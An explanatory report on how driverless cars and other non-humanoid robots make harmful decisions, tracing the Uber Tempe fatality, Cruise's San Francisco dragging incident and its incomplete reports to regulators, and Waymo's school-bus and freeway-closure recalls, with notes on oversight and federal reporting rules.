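# Harm from autonomous decisions by AI in robots that do not look human

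## How machines that do not look human make decisions, and who watches them

A non-humanoid robot is a machine without a human shape that senses its surroundings, decides what to do and acts on the physical world. Self-driving cars, armed drones, missile batteries, surgical arms and warehouse vehicles are examples. Some have injured or killed people, or blocked city streets, through choices that no person made at the time. Here, "decide" means that software selects one action from several based on sensor data, and it doesn't imply a mind. Autonomy is the degree to which a machine does this without a person choosing each action. It describes how a machine performs a particular task more than the machine as a whole. For example, a drone may navigate by itself but fire only when an operator presses a button.

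Official definitions of a robot do not require it to make decisions. The International Organization for Standardization defines an industrial robot, in the wording that the International Federation of Robotics (IFR) uses, as an "automatically controlled, reprogrammable multipurpose manipulator programmable in three or more axes". This includes an arm that only repeats one weld and has no sensor to detect a person in its way. Counts of robots therefore include many machines that make almost no decisions. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, notes that the usual statistics also do not show whether a robot runs on a general AI model or which tasks it has taken over from people.

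### Where the machines are

IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, from September 2026, reports that 5 million industrial robots were operating in factories in 2025, more than twice as many as seven years earlier. Factories installed over 600,000 robots in 2025. China accounted for 59% of them, and the United States was second with almost 38,500.

Outside the factory, IFR's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* counts almost 250,000 professional service robots sold in 2025, including 117,500 that move goods in warehouses and other logistics work. Suppliers also sold 8,400 surgical robots and about 34 million household robots. These figures cover only the 238 suppliers sampled, so the true totals are probably higher.

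According to the same release, about 7,000 full-size humanoids were sold in 2025, and most current uses of humanoids are specialised and often need a human to operate the machine remotely. Many buyers wanted them to produce AI training data, not to do work, according to Antena 3's *Peste cinci milioane de roboți lucrează deja în fabricile din întreaga lume*, a Romanian account of the figures, which adds that carmakers testing humanoids usually have fewer than ten. Factories thus installed roughly 85 industrial robots for every full-size humanoid sold. The gap may narrow, as Bank of America forecasts 90,000 humanoid deliveries in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030, according to Antena 3.

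Robotaxis, driverless cars that carry paying passengers, are few by comparison, but they move at speed among people who never agreed to share the road with them. Waymo, the self-driving company of Google's parent Alphabet, had 4,000 cars in October 2026 and planned to have 20,000 by the end of 2027, according to DiMauro's *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (2026). The Chinese company Pony AI's notice to the Hong Kong stock exchange, *內幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未經審計財務業績* (2026), reports 2,768 robotaxis on 30 September and a target of 3,500 by the end of the year. Huxiu's *小马智行：Robotaxi放量，能否持续增长？* (2026) reports that Pony AI's rival WeRide had more than 1,800 vehicles at the end of July, and that Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the search company Baidu, was in 30 cities by October. Together, the companies had more than 8,500 vehicles, not counting Apollo Go's.

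### One decision, step by step

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car from the ride-hailing company Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an employee behind the wheel to supervise. In 2019 the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, published findings detailed enough to trace a single decision from the first radar return to the brakes.

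**Sensing.** A self-driving car senses its surroundings with cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The Uber car's radar detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which was enough time to stop.

**Classifying.** Software then sorts each detected object into a category such as vehicle, bicycle or pedestrian. The label matters because the software should expect a walking person to behave differently from a parked car. In Tempe, the software kept changing the label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other".

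**Predicting.** The software estimates where an object will go next from its label and recent movement. Uber's program discarded the movement history each time the label changed, so it kept treating Herzberg as a newly detected object and could not predict that she was crossing. Its designers also had not accounted for pedestrians who cross outside a marked crossing.

A planning program compares possible actions, such as carrying on, slowing down or steering around an obstacle, and selects one. Uber's software calculated that a collision was 1.2 seconds away, but the company's engineers had built in a one-second delay before any emergency braking so that the car would not brake violently for false alarms.

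**Moving.** The system sends the chosen action to the motors, brakes and steering, which take time to respond. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds remained before the crash. The car was still travelling at about 63 km/h when it hit her.

Many planners make the fourth step by giving each outcome a cost and choosing the action whose average cost, weighted by probability, is lowest. In symbols,

$$a^* = \arg\min_{a \in A} \sum_{s} P(s \mid x)\, C(a, s)$$

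where $A$ is the set of available actions, $x$ is the sensor data, $s$ runs over the situations that the car might be in, $P(s \mid x)$ is the probability of each situation given the data, and $C(a, s)$ is the cost of taking action $a$ in situation $s$. The probabilities come from the classifying and predicting steps. The costs come from people, or from a training process that people set up.

An invented example shows how much hangs on the costs. A delivery vehicle detects something in its lane. The software gives a 2% probability that it is a crouching child and 98% that it is an empty bag. The vehicle can brake hard or carry on. Braking costs 5 units whatever the object is, since a car behind might run into it. Carrying on costs nothing if the object is a bag and 200 if it is a child. The expected costs are then

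- brake: $5$
- carry on: $0.02 \times 200 + 0.98 \times 0 = 4$

and the vehicle carries on. Now raise the cost of hitting a child from 200 to 300 and leave everything else alone. Carrying on now costs $0.02 \times 300 = 6$, and the vehicle brakes. The choice flips at 250.

With the higher weight, the vehicle will brake hard for 49 bags for every child if the 2% estimate is accurate, and passengers and drivers behind will complain about the stops for bags. Uber's one-second delay was meant to reduce the same kind of unnecessary braking. The vehicle would also have braked with the weight left at 200 if the classifier had put the probability at 3%. A bad estimate or a bad weight can therefore lead to the same collision, and someone watching from the pavement could not tell which was responsible. An investigator needs the machine's internal records to find out.

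### Rules, classifiers and general-purpose models

The software at each step can take different forms, which fail differently. One form is a rule written by a programmer, such as "stop if anything comes within two metres". Anyone with access to the code can read and check the rule, but it may fail in situations the programmer did not cover, such as a person crossing the road away from a marked crossing.

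A trained classifier learns from examples instead of following a list of written rules. Engineers show it many labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The classifier can then handle variety that no one could write rules for. But nobody can point to a line of code that made it label a person "other", and its confidence can be badly wrong on things unlike its training examples. Most self-driving cars have combined trained networks for perception with rules that limit what the planner may do.

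Training now shapes more of the decision itself. Pony AI describes refining its driving software by reinforcement learning, in which the program drives repeatedly through simulated traffic and an algorithm strengthens whatever scored well. The company says it does this because imitating human drivers cannot take a system beyond the limits of human driving data. Under this method, the penalties in the formula become part of the score, and the finished network may weigh outcomes in ways that its engineers never wrote down.

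The most far-reaching approach uses one general-purpose model, trained on very broad data, to handle perception, planning and control for many tasks and sometimes for many kinds of robot body. Models of this kind that turn images and instructions directly into movement are called vision-language-action models. Liu judged that such systems were mostly still in research, pilots or early sales, and noted that once they spread, a software update could bring an improvement to every machine. An update that contained a mistake could reach every machine in the same way.

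### In the loop, on the loop, out of the loop

Three phrases common in debates about weapons describe a person's role in a machine's decisions. With a human *in* the loop, the machine waits for a person to approve each consequential action. With a human *on* the loop, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out* of the loop, the machine acts and nobody can intervene in time.

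Having a person in or on the loop does not guarantee effective oversight. A person in the loop who has four seconds and one screen may approve whatever appears on it, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. A person on the loop needs to notice the problem, understand it and act before the harm is done. Uber's car sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before it hit Herzberg. No one could have responded to that alert in time, though an attentive operator could have seen her earlier through the windscreen.

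For cars there is a finer scale, which the engineering association SAE International maintains and which regulators in many countries use.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gives warnings or momentary help | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Does the rest and watches the road |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road the whole time |
| 3 | Does all the driving in set conditions | Takes over on request |
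| 4 | Does all the driving in set conditions and can bring itself to a stop | Nothing, within those conditions |
| 5 | Does all the driving wherever a human could | Nothing |

From level 3 upwards, the standard's term for the system is automated driving system, or ADS. The levels define who is responsible for driving, not how well the system drives, so a level 4 car can be worse than a level 2 car with a careful person in it. At level 2, the human is on the loop. Level 3 is awkward because it lets a person stop paying attention and then requires them to start again at short notice.

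Robotaxis with an empty driver's seat are level 4. When such a car cannot continue normally, it is designed to reach a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping. Operators also employ remote assistants, who respond to the car's requests or suggest a path while the car keeps driving itself. None of the three phrases describes this arrangement well. A remote assistant can correct a car that has stopped and sent a request, but if the software assigns high confidence to a wrong decision, it may not send one.

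### Where oversight can act

People can prevent or correct harm by watching the machine as it works. A regulator can also refuse permission before the machine goes into use, investigators can establish afterwards what went wrong, and courts can hold someone liable. All four safeguards were available in the Tempe case, and each had gaps.

Arizona had invited companies to test self-driving cars and required little of them for approval. The safety board listed the state's insufficient oversight among the factors that contributed to the death. Even strict approval has a limit that did not apply to older machinery, because the software on the road a year later may have changed since the regulator examined it.

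The only person supervising the car was an employee who was looking at a phone. Uber had put two people in each test car until some months earlier, when it cut the number to one. The safety board named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, but it also faulted the company for failing to guard against the boredom that sets in when a machine nearly always works. This is a persistent problem with having a human on the loop, because supervisors become less practised and less alert as the machine becomes more reliable.

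The investigation went best because the car had recorded what its software computed, and the board had the technical staff and legal power to get that record. A good investigation can also lead to repairs in more than one machine, as when Waymo changed the software across its fleet after its robotaxis had driven past stopped school buses. How quickly that happens varies. Liu proposes measuring the time from when someone verifies a problem to when an institution takes substantive action, such as changing an enforceable duty or opening a formal review. Public statements do not count. The article is mostly about jobs and its case is conceptual, but the measure suits injuries equally well.

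Liability fell on the operator, who had the least influence over the design. Prosecutors found no basis in 2019 for criminal charges against Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received probation. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls people in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Liu's article gives a structural reason to expect more such cases. The company that supplies a model or a cloud platform may shape what a robot can do, while the harm occurs at a site run by another firm, and it can be hard to connect the two under laws that assign duties by product or by sector.

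### Whether appearance changes blame

The public, like prosecutors and courts, assigns blame, and some evidence suggests that how it does so depends on what a machine looks like. *Sacrifice One For the Good of Many?* (Malle, Scheutz and colleagues, 2015) reports two online experiments with 316 people in all. Participants read about a runaway train carrying four miners towards their deaths. A repairman, or in other versions a repair robot, could switch the train to a side track, where it would kill one miner. Participants expected the robot, more than the man, to sacrifice the one miner, and they blamed the robot more than the man for doing nothing. They blamed the man more for switching the train than for doing nothing.

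The follow-up added pictures of the robots. Malle and Scheutz (2016), in *Inevitable Psychological Mechanisms Triggered by Robot Appearance*, report that the pattern of judgment reversed depending on whether people saw a mechanical or a humanoid robot. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?*, a companion paper from the same year, describes three studies with the same dilemma. People blamed the mechanical-looking robot more for inaction than for action, the opposite of how they judge humans. They did not judge the humanoid differently from humans in this way. The difference came from the picture, since the written story was the same each time.

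A later project at the University of Helsinki also found that a robot's appearance affects how people judge its decisions. Neuroscience News' *The Appearance of Robots Affects Our Perception of the Morality* reports that participants read trolley-style stories in which the decision-maker was a human, an ordinary-looking robot, a somewhat humanoid robot or a strongly humanoid one. They rated the humanoids' decisions as less ethical than the same decisions by the human or the ordinary robot. The project was not a strict replication of the American work, because participants rated how moral the decision was rather than how much blame the agent deserved. They also judged the humanoids more harshly than a person, whereas people in the American work treated the two much the same.

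The experiments do not show that people overlook harm from machines without faces. Participants readily blamed the mechanical robot in the mine when it let four people die, but they had all read a short text that named the decision-maker and described the deaths, so they had no chance to overlook the harm. Testing for neglect would mean comparing how much press coverage or regulatory action follows similar injuries from humanoid and non-humanoid machines. Only a few thousand humanoids are sold each year, and most are in trials, so there are not yet many injuries to compare.

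## The robotaxi that dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a robotaxi with nobody inside hit a woman in San Francisco and dragged her along the street. The car belonged to Cruise, a company that General Motors (GM) controlled. Unlike Uber's car in Tempe, which never settled on a classification for Elaine Herzberg, the robotaxi had recognised the woman as a pedestrian well before it hit her. Its worst decision was to try to get out of the way of traffic after the collision.

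Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators and the engineering consultancy Exponent to examine the car's behaviour. In January 2024 Cruise (2024) filed both analyses with the California Public Utilities Commission, one of the agencies that had complained about the company. The analyses are detailed but not neutral. Quinn Emanuel's clients were Cruise and GM, and Stanford CIS (2024), a law and technology centre, pointed out that Exponent is known for working with defendants. Much of Exponent's text is redacted.

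### The crash, second by second

At about 9.29 pm the robotaxi and a human-driven Nissan were waiting side by side at a red light, southbound on Cyril Magnin Street, with the robotaxi on the right. When the light changed, both crossed Market Street. On the far side a woman had stepped into the road against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and paused in the Nissan's. The Nissan hit her without braking, carried her on its bonnet and roof for 1.7 seconds and threw her to the right. Its driver fled soon afterwards.

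The times below count from the moment when the robotaxi first touched her.

| Time | Event | Robotaxi's speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h | 28 km/h |
| 1.17 s before | She comes off the Nissan | 29 km/h |
| 0.78 s before | She lands in the robotaxi's lane, about 6.5 m short of the point of impact | 30 km/h |
| 0.25 s before | The robotaxi starts to brake and steer right | 31 km/h |
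| 0 | The front bumper hits her | 30 km/h |
| 0.23 s after | The left front wheel runs over her | Slowing |
| 1.78 s after | The car stops, for less than 0.1 s | 0 |
| 1.83 s after | It sets off again with her underneath | Up to 12 km/h |
| 5.8 s after | The software registers a fault and orders a stop | Moving |
| 8.8 s after | The car comes to rest, about 6 m further on | 0 |

The pedestrian survived with severe injuries. Exponent concluded that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. It allowed 2 to 3 seconds for a driver to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake. A driver who reacted when the Nissan hit her would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds but had only 2.9. Even with a quicker reaction, a driver who responded only when she landed in the lane would have needed at least 2.2 seconds but had 0.78.

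That comparison favors the software, because a computer does not need two seconds to react. Exponent calculated that a braking command 0.78 seconds before contact would have avoided her, and the Nissan had struck her more than two seconds before that. The robotaxi's predicted paths for the woman and the Nissan indicated a possible collision, but its planner checked only whether either of them would cross its own path, not what might happen if they hit each other. Exponent still wrote that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to the first impact. This is hard to reconcile with the 0.78-second figure, and any explanation is redacted.

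### Why the car pulled over

After an impact, Cruise's collision program estimated how serious it was and chose a response. Its inputs included the kind of object and the part of the car that had hit it. The program chose an emergency stop for serious collisions and, for milder ones, what Cruise called an "outermost lane stop", in which the car pulls over to the edge of the road.

To work out where the impact had occurred, the program used the object's last position in the tracking data. The woman lay face down, and the lidar detected only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore did not match her real position, and the program recorded a side impact. Unlike in Tempe, the error did not come from how the software labelled her, because the program treated every object that wasn't a vehicle as it would treat a pedestrian.

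The robotaxi was already in the outermost lane, so it could have met the requirement by staying where it was. But a second error, a mislabelled lane edge in Cruise's map, led the software to search for another place to stop.

Cruise's engineers had a sensible reason for the rule. A car that sits in a live lane after a scrape blocks traffic, and someone may run into it. Pulling over lets it reach its minimal risk condition away from moving vehicles. The cost formula from the Tempe discussion shows when this reasoning breaks down. Suppose, with invented numbers, that staying in the lane costs 1 unit and dragging a person costs 1,000, and let $p$ be the probability that someone is under the car. Pulling over is the cheaper choice only when

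$$1000\,p < 1$$

or when $p$ is below one in a thousand. That may well hold after a sideswipe. It does not hold after a car has driven straight into a person lying on the road. By tying the response to the type of collision, the engineers had in effect fixed $p$ in advance, so one wrong entry for the point of impact reversed the answer.

The car did not correct its mistake afterwards, although a camera on its left side showed her feet and lower legs the whole time. The software briefly detected the legs but did not classify or track them. Exponent noted that an attentive driver would have known that the car had hit something and would not have driven on without looking. Staying in place can also cause problems, as later fleet-wide stoppages showed, but here it was plainly the better choice.

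The car finally stopped because its left rear wheel was turning out of step with the others as her body resisted the car's movement, which the software wrongly registered as a malfunction. Without that mismatch, the car might have kept driving for up to 30 metres or a full block to find a place to stop.

Remote assistants in Arizona had a connection to the car but gave it no instructions until it had made its final stop. According to a Cruise interviewer's notes, one recalled seeing and hearing "the bumps" and another saw the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel could not confirm either account. Even if both are right, nobody had time to tell the car to stay where it was, because its first stop lasted less than a tenth of a second.

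### What Cruise told the regulators

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent a 14-second video that did not show the dragging, according to the report's timeline, quoted by The Autopian. At 3.45 am Cruise's director of systems integrity, Matthew Wood, worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman beneath it, and told colleagues in the company's emergency chat channel. Staff had the full 45-second video by 6.28 am. More than 100 employees had heard about the dragging before the day's first briefing for officials.

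Cruise's leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that had blamed their car for the whole crash and left out the Nissan. The company's press team kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the robotaxi had stopped immediately after hitting the pedestrian. Early messages to some regulators gave the same incomplete account, according to documents that Bloomberg reviewed and Fortune (2024) described.

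For the briefings on 3 October, Cruise planned to play the full video and wait for questions. The first federal briefing was with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. Notes from Cruise's preparation show that a company lawyer considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". During the meeting, the video kept cutting out on Wood's home internet connection, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Wood either said or agreed that the last thing anyone would want is to move the car with a pedestrian underneath, probably referring to the rescue. Cruise sent NHTSA the full video that afternoon.

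Cruise briefed the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues the permits for driverless cars, an hour after it briefed NHTSA. DMV officials say the footage they saw ended at the first stop. All but one of the Cruise employees who took part say Wood played the full video, though several remember connection trouble. A forensic check of Wood's computer did not settle which account was right. Cruise did not upload the video to the DMV until 13 October.

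The plan worked once, at 3.30 pm, when Wood played the video without interruption to San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials. A fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. The officials watched the video as many as six times, and Cruise's staff confirmed what they were seeing. The DMV later learned of the dragging from another agency rather than from Cruise.

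A bad connection is a less plausible explanation for what Cruise left out of its written reports. NHTSA required companies to describe "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details". A paralegal who did not know about the dragging drafted the first report, and two lawyers who did know received the draft. Cruise filed it without mentioning the dragging. In the ten-day report, Cruise repeated this account and added that there were no updates. Only the third report, filed on 3 November after GM pressed for a fuller account, disclosed that the car had pulled the woman forward.

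### Muddle or concealment

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors. They found that the evidence did not establish an intention to mislead regulators. Their best argument is that a company trying to hide the dragging from the DMV would hardly have sent the video to NHTSA on the same day. They blamed poor leadership, bad coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials, and Cruise accepted their conclusions.

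However, colleagues recalled hearing that someone who attended the DMV meeting had said afterwards that Cruise had "dodged a bullet". The lawyers reasoned that feeling relieved after the meeting does not prove there had been a plan. That is reasonable, but they interviewed no regulators, so their account of what officials saw and understood comes almost entirely from the people under suspicion.

The regulators put less weight on motive. The DMV held that Cruise had a duty to tell it about the second movement, and that the omission itself endangered the public because it kept the department from judging whether the cars were safe. The utilities commission accused Cruise of withholding information for 15 days. An official of the California Highway Patrol, which had joined the DMV briefing, told Cruise that they felt "punked". Quinn Emanuel agreed that playing a video did not fulfill the company's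 duty to explain, but Cruise's intent remained in dispute.

Federal prosecutors took a harsher view, and in November 2024 Cruise admitted that it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. It agreed to pay a $500,000 fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, which means prosecutors drop the charge if the company keeps to set terms. Companies sometimes make such admissions to avoid a trial, so this one has less weight than a verdict, but it is still hard to reconcile with the explanation that a bad internet connection was to blame.

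### Suspension, recall and the end of the business

The day after the crash, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer decided against it, and Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". The cars stayed on the road for another three weeks.

NHTSA opened an investigation on 16 October. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless service and driverless testing, citing the car's behaviour and the company's failure to disclose it. By Liu's measure of institutional delay, the first formal review came 13 days after Cruise knew what had happened, and the first action that took cars off the road came after 21 days.

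Cruise paused its driverless cars in other states within days of the suspension. On 2 November it filed a software recall covering 950 vehicles, which is a formal report to NHTSA of a safety defect that a software update will fix. Cruise reported that a car with the new software would have stayed still in the same situation. Waymo later used the same recall procedure.

Vogt resigned, and Cruise dismissed nine executives and cut 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). Cruise had offered the utilities commission $75,000 to settle its case, but the commission imposed a $112,500 penalty in June 2024. NHTSA added a $1.5 million penalty that September for the incomplete crash reports. Together with the prosecutors' fine, these penalties came to about $2.1 million.

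GM had spent more than $10 billion on Cruise by December 2024, when it stopped funding the robotaxi business. It cited the time and money needed to expand and the growing competition, so the crash does not fully explain the decision. Still, losing permission to operate hurt the company far more than the fines did, and 14 months after the crash Cruise had not brought back its driverless service.

### Federal reporting duties since the crash

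Cruise breached a crash-reporting duty that NHTSA introduced in a 2021 standing order. NHTSA explains that its earlier sources of timely crash reports were limited and varied by manufacturer. Its *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023) was in force when the robotaxi hit the woman. The penalty settlement placed extra reporting duties on Cruise, but the next revision of the order relaxed the rules for the industry.

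Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), which took effect that June, a company has five days to report a crash involving an automated vehicle if someone died, went to hospital or was struck while on foot or on a bicycle. The same deadline applies if an airbag deployed or, for vehicles with an automated driving system (ADS), if a vehicle was towed away. Companies report less serious ADS crashes monthly, and no longer have to report some minor ones. A company that fails to report fully or truthfully risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

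A crash like the one in San Francisco would still require a report under the 2025 order. The longer deadline might help, since Cruise's paralegal filed about 17 hours after the collision and five days gives a company time to ask its engineers. But companies no longer have to update their reports at fixed intervals, only when they receive materially new or different information. Cruise's lawyers knew about the dragging before the first report was filed, so a company in the same position might see nothing new to add. Companies are supposed to contact NHTSA if they find an error, but that only helps if the company admits that an omission is an error. A company can also ask NHTSA to keep its written account of a crash confidential.

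Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, welcomed that the reporting programme had survived but objected that the new version removed some duties and did little about underreporting. NHTSA defends the changes as a way to focus on serious crashes. In a May 2026 notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities*, the agency declined to expand the order and estimated that reporting would take companies 19,208 hours a year.

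The duties still applied in 2026, and the order's three-year term runs to April 2028, but their legal basis was less secure than that term suggests. Under US law, nobody has to answer a federal information request that lacks valid approval from the White House budget office. That office approved the previous version for three years in March 2023, and in the May notice NHTSA asked it to reinstate the approval. A permanent regulation would give the duties a firmer basis. Mondaq, a legal news site, reported in 2025 that NHTSA would propose one that November, but the agency was still planning it the following May.

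Reporting rules do not specify what a driverless car should do after it hits someone. In July 2026, NHTSA began its first revision of federal guidance on automated vehicles since 2017, according to Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026). The revision covers remote assistance and post-crash protocols, among other subjects. The agency was also starting work on the first national performance standard for these vehicles, under a three-year partnership with an SAE affiliate.

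## Robotaxis that passed school buses and entered closed roadworks, 2025–2026

In 2025, Waymo's driverless cars repeatedly drove past school buses that had stopped to load or unload children. From April 2026, some of them also drove into freeway lanes that road crews had closed. No injuries are on record from either problem. In each case, Waymo diagnosed a fault, updated every affected car and filed a recall, but its cars later did the same thing again.

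### Stopped school buses in Atlanta and Austin

All 50 US states require drivers to stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a small stop sign on its side, is extended. On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta approached such a bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus and away along its left side, passing close to children who were getting off. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that a local television station broadcast a video of the incident. NHTSA opened an inquiry on 17 October. According to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), other incidents were likely because Waymo's fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

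Atlanta's school district counted six cases of Waymo cars passing stopped school buses between May and 11 November, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In Austin, cameras on the buses film passing vehicles. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), a letter to Waymo from the school district's lawyer dated 20 November, reported 19 violations since the start of the school year. In one, the car drove on while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. Five happened after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that new software had dealt with the problem. The district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5.20 to 9.30 am and from 3 to 7 pm until it could guarantee that they would obey the law.

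Four days later, an NHTSA official asked Waymo by email whether it had stopped or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo refused. The district's police chief told CNN that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk (Wilkins, 2025, *Waymo's Software Patch to Not Run Down Children Getting Off School Buses*). By 1 December, the district had counted 20 violations (CBS News, 2025, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*).

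The safety researcher Phil Koopman pointed out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Waymo had alternatives to stopping service, such as putting safety drivers in the cars or using bus-tracking apps to keep the cars away from school buses.

### Why the cars drove on

Waymo explained the fault on 10 December in its recall form, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which covered 3,067 vehicles.

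Waymo programs its cars not to obstruct "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. After a car had stopped for a school bus, the software sometimes calculated that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car off to clear the path. Moving is sensible when a city bus needs to get past in a narrow street, but when a school bus is stopped with its stop arm out, the law requires other vehicles to wait.

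The feature had existed for some time without causing this behaviour. The trouble began with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. Waymo's engineers had changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do, and with the new predictions, cars registered a blocked bus where they previously had not. This altered the effect of a planning rule that nobody had edited. Such a fault is hard to catch by checking parts separately, because an engineer who reviewed the rule would have found nothing new in it, and the new prediction method may well have been more accurate on average.

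Waymo's engineers identified the behaviour in October, and on 30 October the company decided to release a correction ahead of its normal schedule. It installed the correction on every affected car between 5 and 17 November. The corrected software no longer prioritises getting out of the way over waiting for a school bus. Waymo's safety board did not decide on a recall until 2 December, so the recall changed no software. It put the defect on the public record, with a named remedy that NHTSA could later check.

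The explanation covers only some of the incidents. Waymo attributed 12 traffic citations to the fault, all from 25 September to 14 November. The Austin and Atlanta school districts had counted 26 violations between them by early December. Some of those may not have led to citations, but Atlanta's count starts in May, three months before the faulty release, and Austin's twentieth violation came after the fix.

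Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, nonetheless said that the November updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping* (2025). Koopman's rough estimate was that they had been perhaps ten times worse. Human drivers also pass stopped school buses often. School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* cites a 2025 survey that put illegal passings at about 39.3 million in a year. A fair comparison would need the share of stopped buses that Waymo's cars pass illegally and the same share for human drivers, because total violations don't account for how many stopped buses each group meets.

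### The remote assistant who answered "No"

At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that was picking up children on the other side of the road. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used video to reconstruct what happened next. According to its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop. Three human drivers then passed the bus. The car sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and a fourth driver passed while it waited for a reply. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the driver behind followed.

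Unlike in Tempe and San Francisco, where no person corrected the software's mistake in time, the software here made the right choice and a person reversed it. The car sent the right question to an assistant, and it is still unknown why the assistant answered wrongly. The assistant may have thought the bus's signals were off because traffic was flowing past it, but that is a guess.

How much a second opinion is worth depends on how the software uses it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the car puts the probability of a loading school bus at 90%, and that assistants answer such questions wrongly 1% of the time. After a "No", the probability of a loading bus is

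$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.01}{0.9 \times 0.01 + 0.1 \times 0.99} \approx 0.083$$

or about one in twelve. A car that takes the answer as final drives on. A car that feeds the 8% back into the expected-cost rule would probably stay where it is, because waiting costs a minute and hitting a child costs far more. Waymo could also require a second assistant to agree before a car passes a possible school bus. That would cut the probability to about 0.1% if the two made their mistakes independently, though they might not if both were looking at the same unclear image.

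Error rates are not public. School Bus Fleet reports that Senator Edward Markey asked Waymo and other companies how often their remote staff step in, and all of them refused to say. Waymo was the only one that employed remote assistants overseas, and many of its assistants had no US driving licence. But the remote assistant who gave the wrong answer on 12 January was in Michigan, so moving the overseas work back to the United States would not have prevented that error.

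Two days later a Waymo car passed another Austin bus, this one on a route for children with special needs. The NTSB, which can only recommend changes, then opened an investigation. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall remedy works, because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. That suggests improvement, but the period includes the summer holidays, and a district without cameras on its buses may miss violations. NHTSA had been collecting reports through its original inquiry, but it did not formally review the remedy until 11 months after Austin's first reported violation following the fix.

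### Into closed freeway lanes

Waymo began offering driverless freeway rides in the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles and Phoenix in November 2025. Earlier that month, its co-chief executive, Tekedra Mawakana, called the Atlanta school bus incident an "edge case" and said freeways have different ones, Baron reports in *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways*. Cruise's chief executive had reportedly used the same phrase about the dragging.

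On 11 April 2026, a Waymo car in Phoenix drove past signs closing a freeway ramp and into planned roadworks. Five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had better ways to track closures. On 18 May, seven of its cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane and into active construction. In CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, a passenger, Elliot Slade, said that his robotaxi sped up among construction signs in May and that police chased it.

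Waymo took its cars off the freeways on 19 May, decided on a recall on 8 June and began updating cars on 16 June. The first version of the recall form, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), is dated 17 June and contains only a general promise of better software. According to the amended version, which Waymo sent to NHTSA on 2 July, cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and every driverless car had the new software by 29 June. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026) dates the return to July.

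The fix failed before the end of the year. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, one tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. An officer swerved in front of it to slow it down, according to *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter, 2026).

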